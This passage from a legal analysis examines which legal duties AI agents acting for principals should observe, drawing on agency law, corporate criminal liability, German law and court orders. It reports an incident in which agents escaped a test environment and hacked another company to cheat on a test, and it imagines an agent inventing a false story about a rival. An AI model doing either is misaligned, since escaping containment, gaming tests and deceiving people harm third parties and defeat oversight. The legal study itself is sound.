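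The argument is sound for general duties. Suppose the bank's agent, without anyone's instructions, had written to the baker with an invented story about a rival lender to keep her business. If a human clerk had done that, both the clerk and the bank might be liable to the rival. If the law required AI agents not to make damaging false statements about others, the agent's story would be a tort, and the bank could be liable for it under respondeat superior.

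Giving an AI agent every duty that an ordinary employee has would not help with the missing notice, because the agent would still not be a creditor. To make respondeat superior apply, the legislature would have to impose the bank's notice duty on the agent, which would gain very little because the bank is already liable. The wish to make principals pay is therefore a reason to give AI agents general duties, but a poor reason to give them their principals' status-based duties, since the injured person can already sue the principal for breaching those.

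Diamantis (2022), in *Employed Algorithms*, would hold corporations liable for harm caused by certain algorithms without asking what duties the algorithms have. He argues that companies have found a loophole in the rules on corporate liability, which arose when only humans could act for a corporation. A company that automates a job may also shed some of the liability that came with it, and he thinks some companies are automating quickly for this reason. He proposes treating certain algorithms as employees for purposes of liability. A corporation "employs" an algorithm if it exercises substantial control over it and derives substantial benefits from it. When such an algorithm causes criminal or civil harm, the corporation should be liable just as it would be for a human employee.

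Diamantis in effect compares the algorithm to an employee of the company. The comparison works well for an algorithm that lies to customers or discriminates against loan applicants, because an employee who did either could make the company liable. In the case of the missing notice, the comparable employee is the clerk, who owed the baker nothing. His proposal also concerns what companies should pay for, so it doesn't support building agents on the independent-helper design.

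Cheong, Hua and colleagues, in *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, object that respondeat superior does not fit the way companies deploy AI. Agency law assumes one principal and one agent, and it treats even a chain of subagents as a series of such pairs. An AI agent, however, has many controllers. One company trains the model, another may host it, a developer adds instructions and tools, and the user types a request. The user can neither see nor change most of what shapes the agent's behaviour. Cheong and colleagues add that liability cannot deter the agent itself, which has no assets, reputation or freedom to lose, and that injured people will struggle to prove which controller caused the harm.

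This is a serious problem for the Restatement's definition of an employee, which depends on who controls the manner and means of the work. It is a smaller problem for Diamantis, because his two tests allow several companies to have substantial control over the same algorithm and benefit from it. The objection is strongest when the agent does something that none of its controllers asked for. It matters much less for the finance director, who ordered the sale. It hardly affects the bank, which would be just as liable to the baker if ten companies had shaped the agent's behaviour.

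### A separate offence for companies

Criminal law has a similar gap. In *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm*, an article for Tech Policy Press, Slabe (2026) starts with a July 2026 incident in which AI agents running on OpenAI's models escaped from an internal test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in an attempt to cheat on the test. Investigators from METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, found that around 700 agents took part in the attack. Humans who did the same would have committed a series of crimes. Slabe concludes that no existing offence squarely fits, because American and English courts both look for a human with a guilty mind before convicting a company. In the United States that person can be any employee acting within the scope of their employment and for the company's benefit, while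 in England it must be a senior manager.

Slabe calls Diamantis's proposal "an elegant repair" but would rather create a new offence. Under respondeat superior, a company's precautions don't matter, so a careful laboratory would be as guilty as a reckless one. Crimes usually also require a state of mind. Diamantis would infer it from patterns of harmful conduct, but prosecutors may find those patterns hard to prove. Slabe also wants to spare prosecutors from having to fit an AI system's behaviour to the elements of crimes written for people.

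Slabe's proposed offence would have two elements. An AI system's conduct must have caused harm above a threshold set in the statute, and the defendant company must have developed and deployed the system, including for internal use. The company could escape conviction by proving that it took reasonable precautions and exercised due diligence. Slabe takes this structure from the British offence of failing to prevent fraud, created by the Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023. Under that offence, a large organisation is guilty if someone associated with it commits fraud to benefit it, unless it proves that it had reasonable procedures to prevent such fraud. He describes his version as in substance a negligence offence in which the defendant must prove that it took care.

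Slabe's offence has some merit in the Hugging Face case because it would avoid a dispute over respondeat superior. It's doubtful that the doctrine would have applied even if the agents were classed as employees. They were doing assigned work, since OpenAI had set them the test. But breaking into another company to cheat looks more like an independent course of conduct that serves no purpose of the employer's, so a court could go either way.

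The offence would not cover the two examples used here, because it applies only to those who both develop and deploy a system, and the bank and the finance director use an AI agent that someone else built. It also does not depend on whose duties the agent should have observed. Slabe ties it to harm so that nobody has to say what crime the AI system committed. A company could therefore be guilty even if its agent broke no rule that would bind a human in its place. A company that had taken good precautions could also be innocent even if its agent did something that would be a crime for anyone.

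### The official position in 2026

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales* now gives England a semi-official answer on vicarious liability. It covers unintended harm, and only under private law, so it does not deal with crimes. The Taskforce published it on 7 July 2026, according to Fountain Court Chambers' *Jacob Turner co-authors UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on AI Harms* (2026). The Ministry of Justice supports the Taskforce, and Sir Geoffrey Vos, one of the country's most senior judges, chairs it.

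The Taskforce accepts O'Keefe's premise. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains that a party can be vicariously liable only for another legal person who is itself liable. An AI system is not a legal person, so no one is vicariously liable for what it does. An employer can still be vicariously liable for an employee who negligently misuses AI. But the Taskforce does not recommend new duties for AI systems, and it expects existing contract and negligence law to deal with most cases.

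After a public consultation, the Taskforce added an analysis of non-delegable duties. These duties close part of the gap in the same way as the bank's notice duty. Mandagere (2026) recounts the analysis's main example in *You could be liable for not using AI*. An NHS Trust, a public body that runs hospitals, buys an AI diagnostic tool from a developer and uses it on patients. If the tool harms a patient, the Trust cannot escape liability by blaming a defect on the developer, because diagnosis is an integral part of the care for which the Trust has assumed responsibility. Employers have a similar duty to provide a safe system of work. Mishcon de Reya report that anyone with such a duty is likely to be liable even if they were not negligent in allowing the use of AI.

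Even so, the principal may be liable only if somebody else was negligent. In *Woodland v Essex County Council* (2013), the leading English case, a ten-year-old girl suffered a serious brain injury in a swimming lesson that a contractor provided for her school. The UK Supreme Court held that the education authority owed her a non-delegable duty, but Lord Sumption's conditions for liability included negligence by the contractor in the task the authority had delegated. In the Taskforce's example, the developer may be at fault. But if a tool misreads a scan and nobody was careless, a court that applied Lord Sumption's condition strictly might find the Trust not liable, because software cannot be negligent in the legal sense. The baker does not face this problem, since the credit statute makes the missing notice itself the breach.

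For other harms, the injured person usually has to prove that the principal or a developer was careless, and lawyers disagree about how hard that will be. Mandagere reports the Taskforce's view that a negligence claim may fail if a reasonable programmer would have struggled to predict how the system failed. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, argue that only the kind of harm has to be foreseeable, not the precise way it came about. In their view, a company that deploys an AI agent cannot plead that the agent's behaviour was unpredictable, because published incidents have shown that agents exceed their instructions. The Taskforce is more helpful to claimants on causation, comparing an autonomous AI system to a child, whose deliberate acts usually do not break the chain of causation between an adult's carelessness and the harm.

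The Taskforce's statement does not bind any court, but courts seem likely to take it seriously. Whittaker's *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* reports that judges have often cited the Taskforce's earlier statements on cryptoassets and digital securities. It calls the new statement "substantial and authoritative", though this praise is not independent, because Whittaker belonged to the expert group that the drafters consulted.

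The United States has no comparable statement. The President signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. It is mainly about cybersecurity, and it directs the Attorney General to give priority to prosecuting "anyone who utilizes AI" to break into or damage a computer. It names the federal statutes on identity fraud, computer fraud and wire fraud, and mentions the use of AI agents to obtain data unlawfully. All of these were already crimes, and the order creates no new offence or rule of civil liability. It also states that it gives nobody a right enforceable in court.

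The wording treats the human as the offender and the AI agent as the means. This fits a thief who sends an agent into a company's network, but fits the Hugging Face incident much less well, because nothing in Slabe's account suggests that anyone at OpenAI used AI in order to break in.

American plaintiffs have brought claims against companies, which can owe legal duties themselves. Blycha and colleagues cite *Mobley v. Workday*, in which a federal court in California in 2024 allowed a claim that a company supplying AI software to screen job applicants had acted as an employer's agent. The alleged agent was the supplier, a legal person, and not its software. They also describe a suit that California filed against OpenAI on 16 November 2026, after several alleged cyberattacks by its agents. The state accuses the company of knowingly developing and testing highly capable models without adequate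 safeguards, and of misleading the public about safety. Both accusations concern OpenAI's own conduct, and neither requires the court to decide whether the agents broke the law.

### Answering for an act and refusing to do it

Someone who favours the extension design might still appeal to section 7.04(2), arguing that if the law judges an authorised act as though the principal had done it, a law-following agent should judge the act the same way before doing it.

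The structure of the section counts against this. It makes the principal liable where the agent's conduct is tortious, and separately where the conduct would be tortious if it were the principal's. If an agent took on its principal's duties whenever it acted for the principal, any act that breached them would be the agent's own tort, and the second provision would be largely superfluous. That provision is needed because an agent can act blamelessly while its principal does wrong. For example, the owner must compensate the buyer for the story about the dry cellar, but nobody would say the estate agent who repeated it should have refused to speak.

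A court can also rely on evidence that the agent did not have when it acted. If a court holds the owner liable, it does so months later, with evidence that he had seen the floods. The estate agent had to decide what to say without that evidence. A designer who copied section 7.04(2) into an AI agent as a test for refusal would therefore have to decide how hard the agent should look for facts about its principal. The section gives no guidance on this because courts do not need any.

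Attribution affects how principals want their agents to behave. A bank that must compensate every applicant who hears nothing will pay for an agent that keeps to the thirty-day limit. The agent would then observe the bank's duty, but only because the bank wants to avoid paying damages. An AI henchman reasons the same way, obeying the law when a breach would hurt its principal too much. This works for the bank, because it gains nothing by failing to write to a baker. It fails for the finance director, who wants the sale to go through and may think that no regulator will notice. She is answerable either way, but the prospect of her punishment gives a merely loyal agent a reason to refuse only if it expects her to be caught.

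## Rules that place a principal's duty on those who act for it

A bank clerk who forgets to write to the baker wrongs his employer but not the baker. Under section 7.02 of the Restatement, an agent is liable in tort to an outsider "only when the agent's conduct breaches a duty that the agent owes" to that outsider. Business Law Today, a magazine for American business lawyers, gives the example of a basketball player's agent who signs a contract with a team on the player's behalf and then carelessly forgets to tell him. The team can't recover its losses from the agent, because he owed his duty of care to the player. The van driver who runs a red light, by contrast, breaches a duty he himself owes to everyone on the road.

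The same rule protects people who run companies. In *Dass v. Yale*, an Illinois case that Business Law Today describes, a company gave a warranty about the condition of some sewer lines and promised to test them further. The court held that the company's manager was not personally liable for either, although a company can only make and break promises through people like him.

Under section 3.05 of the American Law Institute's Restatement, any person can ordinarily act for another, but an agent's own capacity determines what duties the agent takes on towards outsiders. A fifteen-year-old can order furniture on her father's behalf and commit him to pay for it, but her age limits what the shop could claim from her.

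The default in tort law therefore depends on the agent's own legal position, as the independent-helper design does. But in some exceptions, a helper comes under a duty because the principal has it. These exceptions matter to a designer because each has a condition that an AI agent may or may not meet.

### Officers with the power to prevent an offence

The best-known exception in the United States is the responsible corporate officer doctrine, under which a court can convict an officer of a company's regulatory offence even if he took no part in it. The doctrine began with the prosecution of the Buffalo Pharmacal Company, a small business that bought drugs from manufacturers, repacked them under its own label and shipped them to other states. Some were adulterated or wrongly labelled, and the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938 makes it an offence for "any person" to ship such drugs.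 Prosecutors charged both the company and its president, Dotterweich. The jury could not agree about the company but convicted him. According to the case database of the United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime, the trial judge fined him $500 on each of three counts, suspended payment on two of them, and put him on probation for sixty days.

An appeals court reversed the conviction because it thought only the company was the "person" who had shipped the drugs. The Act protects a dealer whose supplier has signed a guarantee that the goods are sound. Normally only the owner of a business would obtain such a guarantee, and the judges doubted that Congress meant an employee's guilt to depend on whether his employer had one.

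The Supreme Court restored the conviction by five votes to four. In *United States v. Dotterweich*, Justice Frankfurter (1943) reasoned that a company can act only through individuals, so everyone with a "responsible share" in the forbidden shipment commits the offence. The prosecution did not have to prove that Dotterweich knew anything was wrong. Someone had to bear the risk of bad drugs, and in Frankfurter's view Congress preferred to put it on people in the trade, who could at least find out what the law required, rather than on helpless customers.

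Frankfurter declined to say which employees have a responsible share, calling any attempt at a definition "too treacherous", and trusted prosecutors, judges and juries to decide each case. That is little help to someone who has to know in advance whether they are included, and the Court gave a fuller test only in 1975.

John Park was the president of Acme Markets, a food chain with about 36,000 employees, 874 shops and sixteen warehouses. In April 1970 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) wrote to him about rodents in the company's Philadelphia warehouse. Late in 1971 its inspectors found rodent droppings and a chewed bale of lime jelly in the Baltimore warehouse. The agency wrote to Acme again in January 1972. Park spoke to the company's vice president for legal affairs, who told him that the head of the Baltimore division was dealing with the problem. When the inspectors returned in March,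 the warehouse was cleaner, but rodents were still contaminating food there.

Acme pleaded guilty, but Park did not. He testified that he left sanitation to dependable subordinates and didn't believe he could have done anything more constructive than what they were already doing. The jury convicted him on all five counts, and the judge fined him $50 for each.

Chief Justice Burger (1975), in *United States v. Park*, upheld Park's conviction and explained when an officer is responsible for an offence. The prosecution must show that the officer's position gave him the responsibility and power to prevent the violation or correct it promptly, and that he did neither. His title alone is not enough, as the trial judge had told the jury, but he need not have known of the violation or taken part in it. His duty is partly to look for violations and correct them, and mainly to set up measures that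 prevent them.

The doctrine doesn't require an officer to do the impossible. If he produces some evidence that he was powerless to prevent or correct the violation, the prosecution must prove beyond reasonable doubt that he had the power to do so. Park's lawyers never asked the judge to instruct the jury on this defense. Burger remarked in a footnote that even if nobody at head office could fully control daily conditions in 874 shops, that did not mean nobody could keep sixteen warehouses free of rats.

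The 1970 letter also counted against Park. It concerned a different warehouse, but most of the people responsible for sanitation were the same in both cities, so the letter had warned him that he couldn't rely on them. By the same reasoning, if Acme had put an AI agent in charge of pest control and it had missed the rats in Philadelphia, Park could hardly have defended himself over Baltimore by saying that he trusted the agent.

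Congress later wrote the doctrine into the Clean Water Act, whose criminal provisions define a "person" to include "any responsible corporate officer". In *United States v. Iverson* (1998), the Ninth Circuit held that these words cover anyone with authority to control the activity that causes the pollution, even if that person never used the authority or the company never formally put them in charge of the activity. The Act's main pollution offences still require at least negligence, so the clause lets prosecutors charge more people, but they must still prove fault.

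### The objection that guilt is personal

Justice Frank Murphy dissented in *Dotterweich*. Nobody had shown or claimed that the company's president knew about the bad drugs. Murphy thought it a fundamental principle that "guilt is personal" and that courts should not lightly impute it to someone with no evil intention. He accepted that a careless president might have to answer to his shareholders for mismanagement. But because a criminal conviction carries a stigma, he would have required clear words from Congress before courts could convict a man for what his company did.

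He also pointed out that early drafts of the 1938 Act had a clause covering officers who authorised, ordered or did the forbidden acts, and that Congress had dropped it. Frankfurter answered that the 1906 food and drug law had already applied to officers, and that Congress wanted its replacement to be stricter. The deletion could support either side, since drafters remove words they think unnecessary as well as words they disagree with. Better evidence comes from 1948, when, according to Burger, the Senate voted to limit criminal liability under the Act to wilful or grossly negligent violations, but a conference between the two houses removed the amendment.

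Burger answered the charge of unfairness by conceding that the duty was demanding and "perhaps onerous", but he thought the public could expect that much of people who "voluntarily assume positions of authority" in businesses that affect its health. This is a good answer in the case of Park, who had chosen to run a food company and whom the FDA had warned, but a weaker one for an officer who had no reason to suspect anything.

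Justice Stewart, who dissented in *Park* with two colleagues, accepted that an officer could be guilty without knowing of the violation. He objected that the trial judge had told the jury to convict Park if he had a responsible relation to the situation, without explaining what made a relation responsible. He thought this amounted to telling the jurors to find Park guilty if they concluded he was guilty. He would have required them to find at least negligence. He added that although Park's fines were small, a first offence could bring a year in prison and a second could bring three.

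Prison became an issue after 2010, when about 56,000 Americans fell ill with salmonella from eggs. Officials traced the outbreak to Quality Egg, an Iowa company. Jack DeCoster owned it, and his son Peter was chief operating officer. Inspectors found live and dead rodents in the laying areas and, in one building, manure piled to the rafters. Employees had also bribed a federal inspector. Both DeCosters pleaded guilty as responsible corporate officers, and prosecutors accepted that they had found nobody at the company who knew the eggs were contaminated. The trial judge fined each man $100,000 and sentenced him to three months in prison.

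On appeal, the DeCosters argued that it was unconstitutional to imprison them for other people's acts. In *United States of America v. Austin DeCoster*, Judge Diana Murphy (2016) held that a responsible officer's liability is not vicarious, because he answers for "his own failure to prevent or remedy" the conditions. The DeCosters had eliminated salmonella on their Maine farms by following consultants' advice. Their Iowa farms had tested positive increasingly often since 2006, yet before July 2010 they had tested the actual eggs only once.

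The other two judges on the panel disagreed about how far this reasoning went. Judge Gruender voted to uphold the sentences only because he believed *Park* requires negligence and the trial judge had found the DeCosters negligent. Judge Beam dissented because he thought the Constitution does not allow prison without a guilty mind. He noted that neither Dotterweich nor Park had gone to prison, and that the federal egg-safety rule took effect only in July 2010, near the end of the period covered by the charges. Since the result depended on Gruender's vote, *DeCoster* is better authority for imprisoning careless officers than for imprisoning blameless ones. If negligence is required, most of the objection in *Dotterweich* no longer applies, because the officer is punished for his own fault.

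Acme had a duty not to hold food in filthy conditions, while Park had his own duty to make the company comply by using his authority to keep the warehouses clean. His duty came from his power over the operation and was not simply the company's duty imputed to him. A packer who personally ships bad food may be guilty without the doctrine, since the Act applies to "any person" who does so. The doctrine extends liability to people who never touched the goods, on the basis of their authority. Most AI agents have much less authority than Park had as president of a supermarket chain.

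### The employee in charge of a company's duty

The Model Penal Code has a rule that can apply to people lower down in a company. The American Law Institute published the code in 1962 as a model for state legislatures, and many have borrowed from it. When a law requires a company to do something, section 2.07(6)(b) makes an agent with "primary responsibility" for carrying out that duty accountable for a reckless failure to do so, just as if the law had placed the duty directly on him. The company remains liable too. In New Jersey, for example, a court can convict a corporation of failing in "a specific duty of affirmative performance imposed on corporations by law", according to the *2024 New Jersey Revised Statutes* (2024).

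Suppose a state makes it an offence for a chemical company not to report a spill. The company's environmental manager, whose job is to make these reports, hears that a tank is leaking and decides to say nothing until after the annual inspection. Under the code, he is accountable as if the law had told him personally to report it. The secretary who would have typed the report is not accountable, because reporting spills was never primarily her responsibility. A manager who honestly believed that the tank was empty is not accountable either, because the code requires recklessness, which means consciously disregarding a risk. The rule is therefore more lenient than *Park*, which required at most negligence. But it applies to whoever has the job of reporting, who may rank far below the president.

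Suppose the company hands the work to an AI agent, which reads the tank sensors, decides which leaks count as spills and files the reports without anyone checking them. A human who did all this would have primary responsibility for the company's duty. But the agent can't be guilty of anything, and the manager who installed it may not have known about the leak it failed to report, in which case he wasn't reckless. The company is still liable, but automating the work may have left no individual liable.

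A designer could reduce this problem by having the agent treat the duty to report as binding on itself. The agent would then file the report even without a reminder and refuse an instruction to wait until the inspection was over.

### Section 14 of the German Criminal Code

German law has a general rule for cases where the principal has a status that a crime requires and the person acting for it does not. Such cases are common because German criminal law punishes human beings, not companies. For example, it is a crime for an employer to withhold workers' social-security contributions. If the employer is a company, the managing director who withholds the money is not himself the employer, so without the rule neither could be guilty.

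Section 14 of the *German Criminal Code (Strafgesetzbuch)* covers offences that depend on "special personal characteristics", the official translation's term for attributes, relationships or circumstances that make someone criminally liable, such as being an employer. If a company has the characteristic, the law treats anyone who acts as a member of the body that represents it as though he had the characteristic too. A court can therefore convict a managing director of an offence that applies only to employers, even though the company is the employer. The same rule applies to partners who represent a partnership and to statutory representatives, such as a child's legal guardian.

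The second part of the section extends beyond the people at the top. It covers anyone whom the owner of a business, or someone the owner has authorised, appoints to manage all or part of it or expressly appoints to perform "autonomous duties" that fall on the owner. The person must be acting on the basis of that appointment. A payroll manager who decides for himself when the contributions go out could meet this description, but a bookkeeper who works out the sums and passes them up for approval probably wouldn't. A legal defect in the appointment makes no difference, so the payroll manager wouldn't fall outside the rule just because his contract turned out to be void.

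The translation's heading for section 14, "Acting as agent", suggests a wider rule than the section contains. The heading "Acting for another", from an older version in the University of Nottingham's *Criminal responsibility of legal persons*, is also too wide, since most people who act for others are not in the owner's place. Under section 28, if a crime requires a special characteristic that a helper or instigator lacks, the court must reduce his penalty. So a bookkeeper who knowingly helped to withhold the contributions could be guilty, but German law would treat him more leniently than the payroll manager, who counts as the employer.

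This rule is the closest in this section to the extension design, because under it a court judges one person's conduct by another's status. But the German legislature extended the principal's status only to those who represent the principal or take over part of its business, and applied a lighter rule to ordinary helpers. That limit is a reason to hesitate before applying the extension design to every AI agent.

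Section 14 can't apply to an AI agent as it stands because, although it covers void appointments, it still requires a person to have been appointed. But it suggests a fairly practical test for designers. An agent that runs the whole payroll unsupervised from month to month is doing what the law would expect of an employer, while one that prepares figures for a human to approve is closer to the bookkeeper. A company could move the same software from the second role to the first in an afternoon by removing the approval step, so the designer can't permanently settle the agent's duties when building it.

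### Court orders that bind a party's helpers

In American federal courts, an injunction (an order to do or refrain from something) can bind people who were never parties to the case. Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 65(d)(2), which Elias, Muller and colleagues (2026) reprint in *Title VIII. Provisional and Final Remedies (Rules 64-71)*, governs this. The order binds the parties, their "officers, agents, servants, employees, and attorneys", and anyone else in "active concert or participation" with any of them. It binds only those who have actual notice of it, through formal service or otherwise.

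Justice Jackson (1945), in *Regal Knitwear Co. v. National Labor Relations Board*, explained that without the rule, a defendant could defeat an order by having other people do what it forbids. The case was about a labour board's order against a knitwear company and its "successors and assigns", meaning whoever took over the business. The company wanted those words removed, but the Court let them stand and held that they could not extend the order further than Rule 65 allows. A court may not punish people who "act independently" and whose own rights it has never considered. Whether someone is in contempt depends on his relations with the party and on what he did, even if the order names a class of people that includes him.

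Courts enforce such orders against outsiders. The Transnational Litigation Blog's *Civil Contempt Orders Against Non-Parties in Parallel Proceedings* describes a New York case in which Fox Corporation had obtained an order against litigation in Mexico. Judge Jed Rakoff held a company in contempt for helping to violate the order, although it was not a party to the case before him.

Suppose a federal judge has ordered a man not to contact his former wife. (Most such orders come from state courts, but many states have rules worded much like Rule 65.) The man asks his assistant to send her a message proposing that they meet. If the assistant has seen the order, it binds him because he is the man's employee and has notice of it, and he would be in contempt if he sent the message. If the assistant has never heard of the order, it doesn't bind him, but the man has still breached it by using him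 to send the message. The former wife's cousin can call her for a chat even if the cousin has read the order, because she is acting independently. But if the cousin agrees to pass on the man's message, she is acting in concert with him and the order binds her too.

If the man gives the same instruction to an AI agent, no judge can hold the software in contempt, and on the usual view the message would simply be the man's own act. Under Rule 65, though, a human in the agent's place who knew of the order would clearly have to refuse. An agent built on the extension design refuses to send the message because the man may not send it. One built on the independent-helper design also refuses if it knows of the order, because a human helper would have to. The two designs could differ only if the agent doesn't know of the order, and then even the extension design would give it no reason to refuse,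 since it wouldn't know of its principal's duty.

The difficulty is deciding when the agent has notice. It plainly does if it has read the order in the man's files, or if the former wife's lawyer has sent it a copy. An order in an unopened message is probably not enough, since the rule requires actual notice. The case is harder if the agent sends one message and the former wife replies that a judge has told the man to leave her alone. A human assistant who read that would know that an order existed, though not exactly what it prohibited. He would be foolish to write to her again without asking to see the order, and the agent should stop at that point too.

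An AI agent can also lose notice of a court order in a way that a person can't. It might read the order in March and have no trace of it in April because the man has started a new session or cleared its memory. A human assistant who forgot the order would still have received notice. A man who wanted to reach his former wife could keep starting new sessions until he had an agent that had no record of the order. A designer who took the purpose of Rule 65 seriously would want the agent to keep a record of court orders that the principal could not quietly delete.

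Once the agent has the order, this duty will often be easier to apply than most, because Rule 65(d)(1) requires the judge to describe the forbidden acts in reasonable detail, and not by referring to another document. Suppose the order allows messages about the children's schooling, and the man wants to ask who is paying for a school trip and whether his former wife ever misses him. The agent can send the first question and leave out the second. If the terms are unclear, a party can ask the court to interpret or modify them, as Jackson pointed out. The agent can't do that itself, but it can suggest that the man's lawyer do it.

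An order against the man does not, however, automatically bind the developer that supplies his AI agent. In *McGraw Hill LLC v. Doe 1*, a federal court struck out the part of a proposed injunction that would have extended it to the defendants' service providers. Some of those providers might not have been acting in concert with the defendants, and the court would not bind them without a hearing. It also warned against drawing any inference from the deletion. If the former wife's lawyer sends the developer a copy of the order and the messages continue, she has a better argument that the developer is participating, but *McGraw Hill* does not guarantee that she would win.

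### Private people who act for the state

Constitutional limits on a government sometimes bind the private people it hires. Otherwise, the government could escape those limits by hiring them. North Carolina paid a private orthopaedic doctor to treat inmates at a state prison. According to an opinion on FindLaw, one inmate tore his Achilles tendon, and the doctor declined to operate and chose another treatment. The inmate sued the doctor for violating the Eighth Amendment, which he could do only if the doctor had acted "under color of state law".

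In *West v. Atkins* (1988), the US Supreme Court held that a private doctor under contract to treat state prisoners acted under color of state law when he treated them. The state must provide adequate medical care to people it has locked up, and it had delegated that function to him. He was not on the state payroll and was free to work elsewhere, but the Court based its decision on his "function within the state system", not the terms of his employment.

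Lower courts have applied *West* to doctors with looser connections to the state. A Virginia prisoner named Conner sued a doctor who had treated him. According to the opinion on Justia, the trial court ruled for the doctor because there was no contract with the state, but the Fourth Circuit reversed. The Sixth Circuit also relied on *West* to hold that another doctor was a state actor, according to the opinion on FindLaw. Private workers who take on the state's constitutional duties don't always get its officials' protections. LSU Law's *Liability of State Contractors* notes that guards at a privately run prison could not claim the immunity from lawsuits that public officials often have.

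The rule for searches is similar, but depends more on why the private person acted. The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches by the government, so it does not apply to a baggage handler who opens a leaking suitcase to see what has spilled. In *United States v. Walther* (1981), however, an airline employee opened a case because he suspected that it held drugs and hoped for a reward from the Drug Enforcement Administration, which had paid him for information before. The Ninth Circuit asked whether the government had known of such searches and accepted them, and whether the employee had meant to help the police or to serve his own ends. It concluded that he had acted as an instrument of the government, so the Fourth Amendment applied to his search.

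These cases support O'Keefe and colleagues' assumption that an AI agent should follow the Constitution when it exercises government power. If a prison replaced its contract doctor with an AI agent that decided which inmates got treatment, the agent would be performing the function that made the Eighth Amendment apply in *West*. Similarly, if a detective told an agent to search a suspect's private messages, the agent would be doing a job that falls under the Fourth Amendment whether the detective does it himself or recruits a private person to do it.

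It is harder to tell whose duties apply when the party an agent works for changes. If an email company uses an AI agent to scan messages for fraud to protect its customers, that is a private search. If a police officer then asks the company to have the agent watch one customer and send him whatever it finds, the agent is now working for the police, though it may be running the same program on the same mailbox. A human employee who agreed to this would probably become an instrument of the government. An agent that considered only its task, and not who had asked for it and why, would miss the change.

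### What an AI agent has in common with these people

Three conditions recur in these rules, though no rule requires all three. An officer must have had the power to prevent the violation, but need not have known about it. Someone who helps a party to a court order must have notice of the order, but needs no authority over anyone. The rules for the German payroll manager and the prison doctor require them to have taken over someone else's function.

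The power that Burger had in mind was authority over an operation, and whether an AI agent has it depends on what its principal allows it to do. The power to refrain from its own acts is not enough, because every agent has that and the condition would exclude nobody. An agent at Acme's warehouse that could stop deliveries and call in exterminators would have had real power over the rats, but one that could only write a weekly summary for the manager would not. The limit in *Park* matters for AI agents too, since it would make no sense to build an agent to answer for conditions it has no means of changing.

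AI agents will probably meet the condition of notice more often than human helpers do, because many agents read everything in their principal's mailbox. But the principal also controls what an agent can see. A finance director can disconnect her agent from the folder that holds the draft results, while the assistant who sits outside her office may still overhear that the quarter went badly.

Whether an agent has taken over a function depends on how much of the work a human still does. The agent that files spill reports without review has taken one over. Most agents today do smaller tasks within someone else's job, so they have not taken over a function. If companies remove more of the human checks, more agents will resemble the payroll manager.

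Burger thought it fair to place a heavy duty on Park because Park had chosen his position. That justification doesn't apply to an AI agent, which doesn't choose its position. The objection Burger was answering doesn't apply either. The dissenting justices worried about convicting and imprisoning people who had done nothing wrong, but nobody goes to prison when an agent refuses to ship eggs. The loss from a mistaken refusal falls on the principal, and perhaps on customers who wanted the eggs. A designer should therefore weigh that loss against the harm the duty prevents, and needn't decide whether the agent deserves the duty.

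The finance director's sale meets few of these conditions. Acme, a German company and the state of North Carolina can act only through people, so unless their duties reach someone who acts for them, no human being has to see that those duties are performed. The finance director is a person who can perform her duty herself by not selling, so someone still has the duty even if her assistant doesn't. Her personal brokerage account is also not a business she has appointed anyone to manage, so even section 14 would give an assistant no reason to treat her status as his.

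Rule 65 is the better precedent for extending the finance director's duty to her agent. The man in the no-contact case is human, as she is, and the order already binds him, but it also binds his helpers because he might otherwise use them to get around it. She could use her agent in the same way. Yet an injunction binds a helper only after a judge has considered the party's case and issued an order describing the forbidden act, and the helper has learned of that order. The ban on insider trading applies without any of these steps, so her agent would have to work out from her job, her shareholding and a draft in her mailbox that she had a duty at all. Rule 65 is therefore a strong reason to build agents that obey any court order against their principal that they have read, but only a modest one to make them treat all their principal's duties as their own.

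## The AI agent as an extension of its principal

An AI agent built on the extension design takes on its principal's duties simply by working for her. This goes further than the rules on court orders and company managers, which bind a helper only under certain conditions. The two main arguments for the design are that whatever a person does through a machine is her own act, and that she could otherwise use the machine to get around her duties.

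### The procedure and the finance director's shares

The agent identifies its principal, lists the duties that come with the principal's status, and refuses any act that would be unlawful if the principal did it. This is O'Keefe's Fictive Approach with the principal always as the imagined human. The principal's status can be hard to determine, and even an agent that knows it still has some choices to make.

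It may be unclear who the principal is. *Superintelligence and Law* (Kolt, 2026) describes a founder who uses AI agents instead of hiring staff to do market research, build a prototype and prepare an investor pitch. One agent collects material from other companies' websites, and Kolt asks whether it complied with their terms of service. Suppose the founder once signed up to one of these sites and agreed not to copy it automatically, but his new company has made no such agreement. As far as that contract goes, the agent must not copy the site if its principal is the founder, but may do so if its principal is the company.

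The agent also has to list the right country's duties. For AI systems in general, Kolt and colleagues mention several possible ways to choose the country, including by where the system operates or where its developer or user is located. Under the extension design, the natural choice is the law that governs the principal's own conduct. A doctor in Munich who uses an American company's agent still has to follow German rules on patient consent.

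In the finance director's case, the main rule is the SEC's Rule 10b5-1, which treats a sale as based on inside information if the seller was aware of the information at the time. She has seen the bad results, so she would break the law by placing the order herself, and the agent refuses to place it. Her awareness is enough, even if the agent has never opened the draft. If her calendar shows that she spent yesterday morning going through the figures with the auditors, the agent has good reason to think she knows them.

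The procedure also has to imagine the principal knowing what the agent knows. Suppose she has been on leave and hasn't seen the draft results, but has told the agent to read her mail and manage her investments. The agent reads the draft and decides to sell. If we imagine her making this sale with only her own knowledge, it looks lawful, because she didn't know the results. She could then profit from inside information whenever she had software read it for her.

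The extension design still sometimes lets her sell before results come out. Rule 10b5-1 has an exception for written plans that a person adopts in good faith before learning the information. If she adopted a plan a year ago to sell 2,000 shares on the first of every month, and met the rule's other conditions, she and her agent may let the next sale go ahead. An agent that blocked all sales by insiders in the weeks before results would be easier to build, but it would be stricter than the law.

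### The instrument theory

Seng and Tan (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence and Agents*, a working paper from the National University of Singapore, give the fullest defence of the view that software is its user's instrument. They borrow an example from the Restatement in which a man trains his dog to fetch beer from the local shop and pays for it later. He owes the money even if the dog goes without being told. Legally, the man buys the beer himself through the dog, which isn't his agent.

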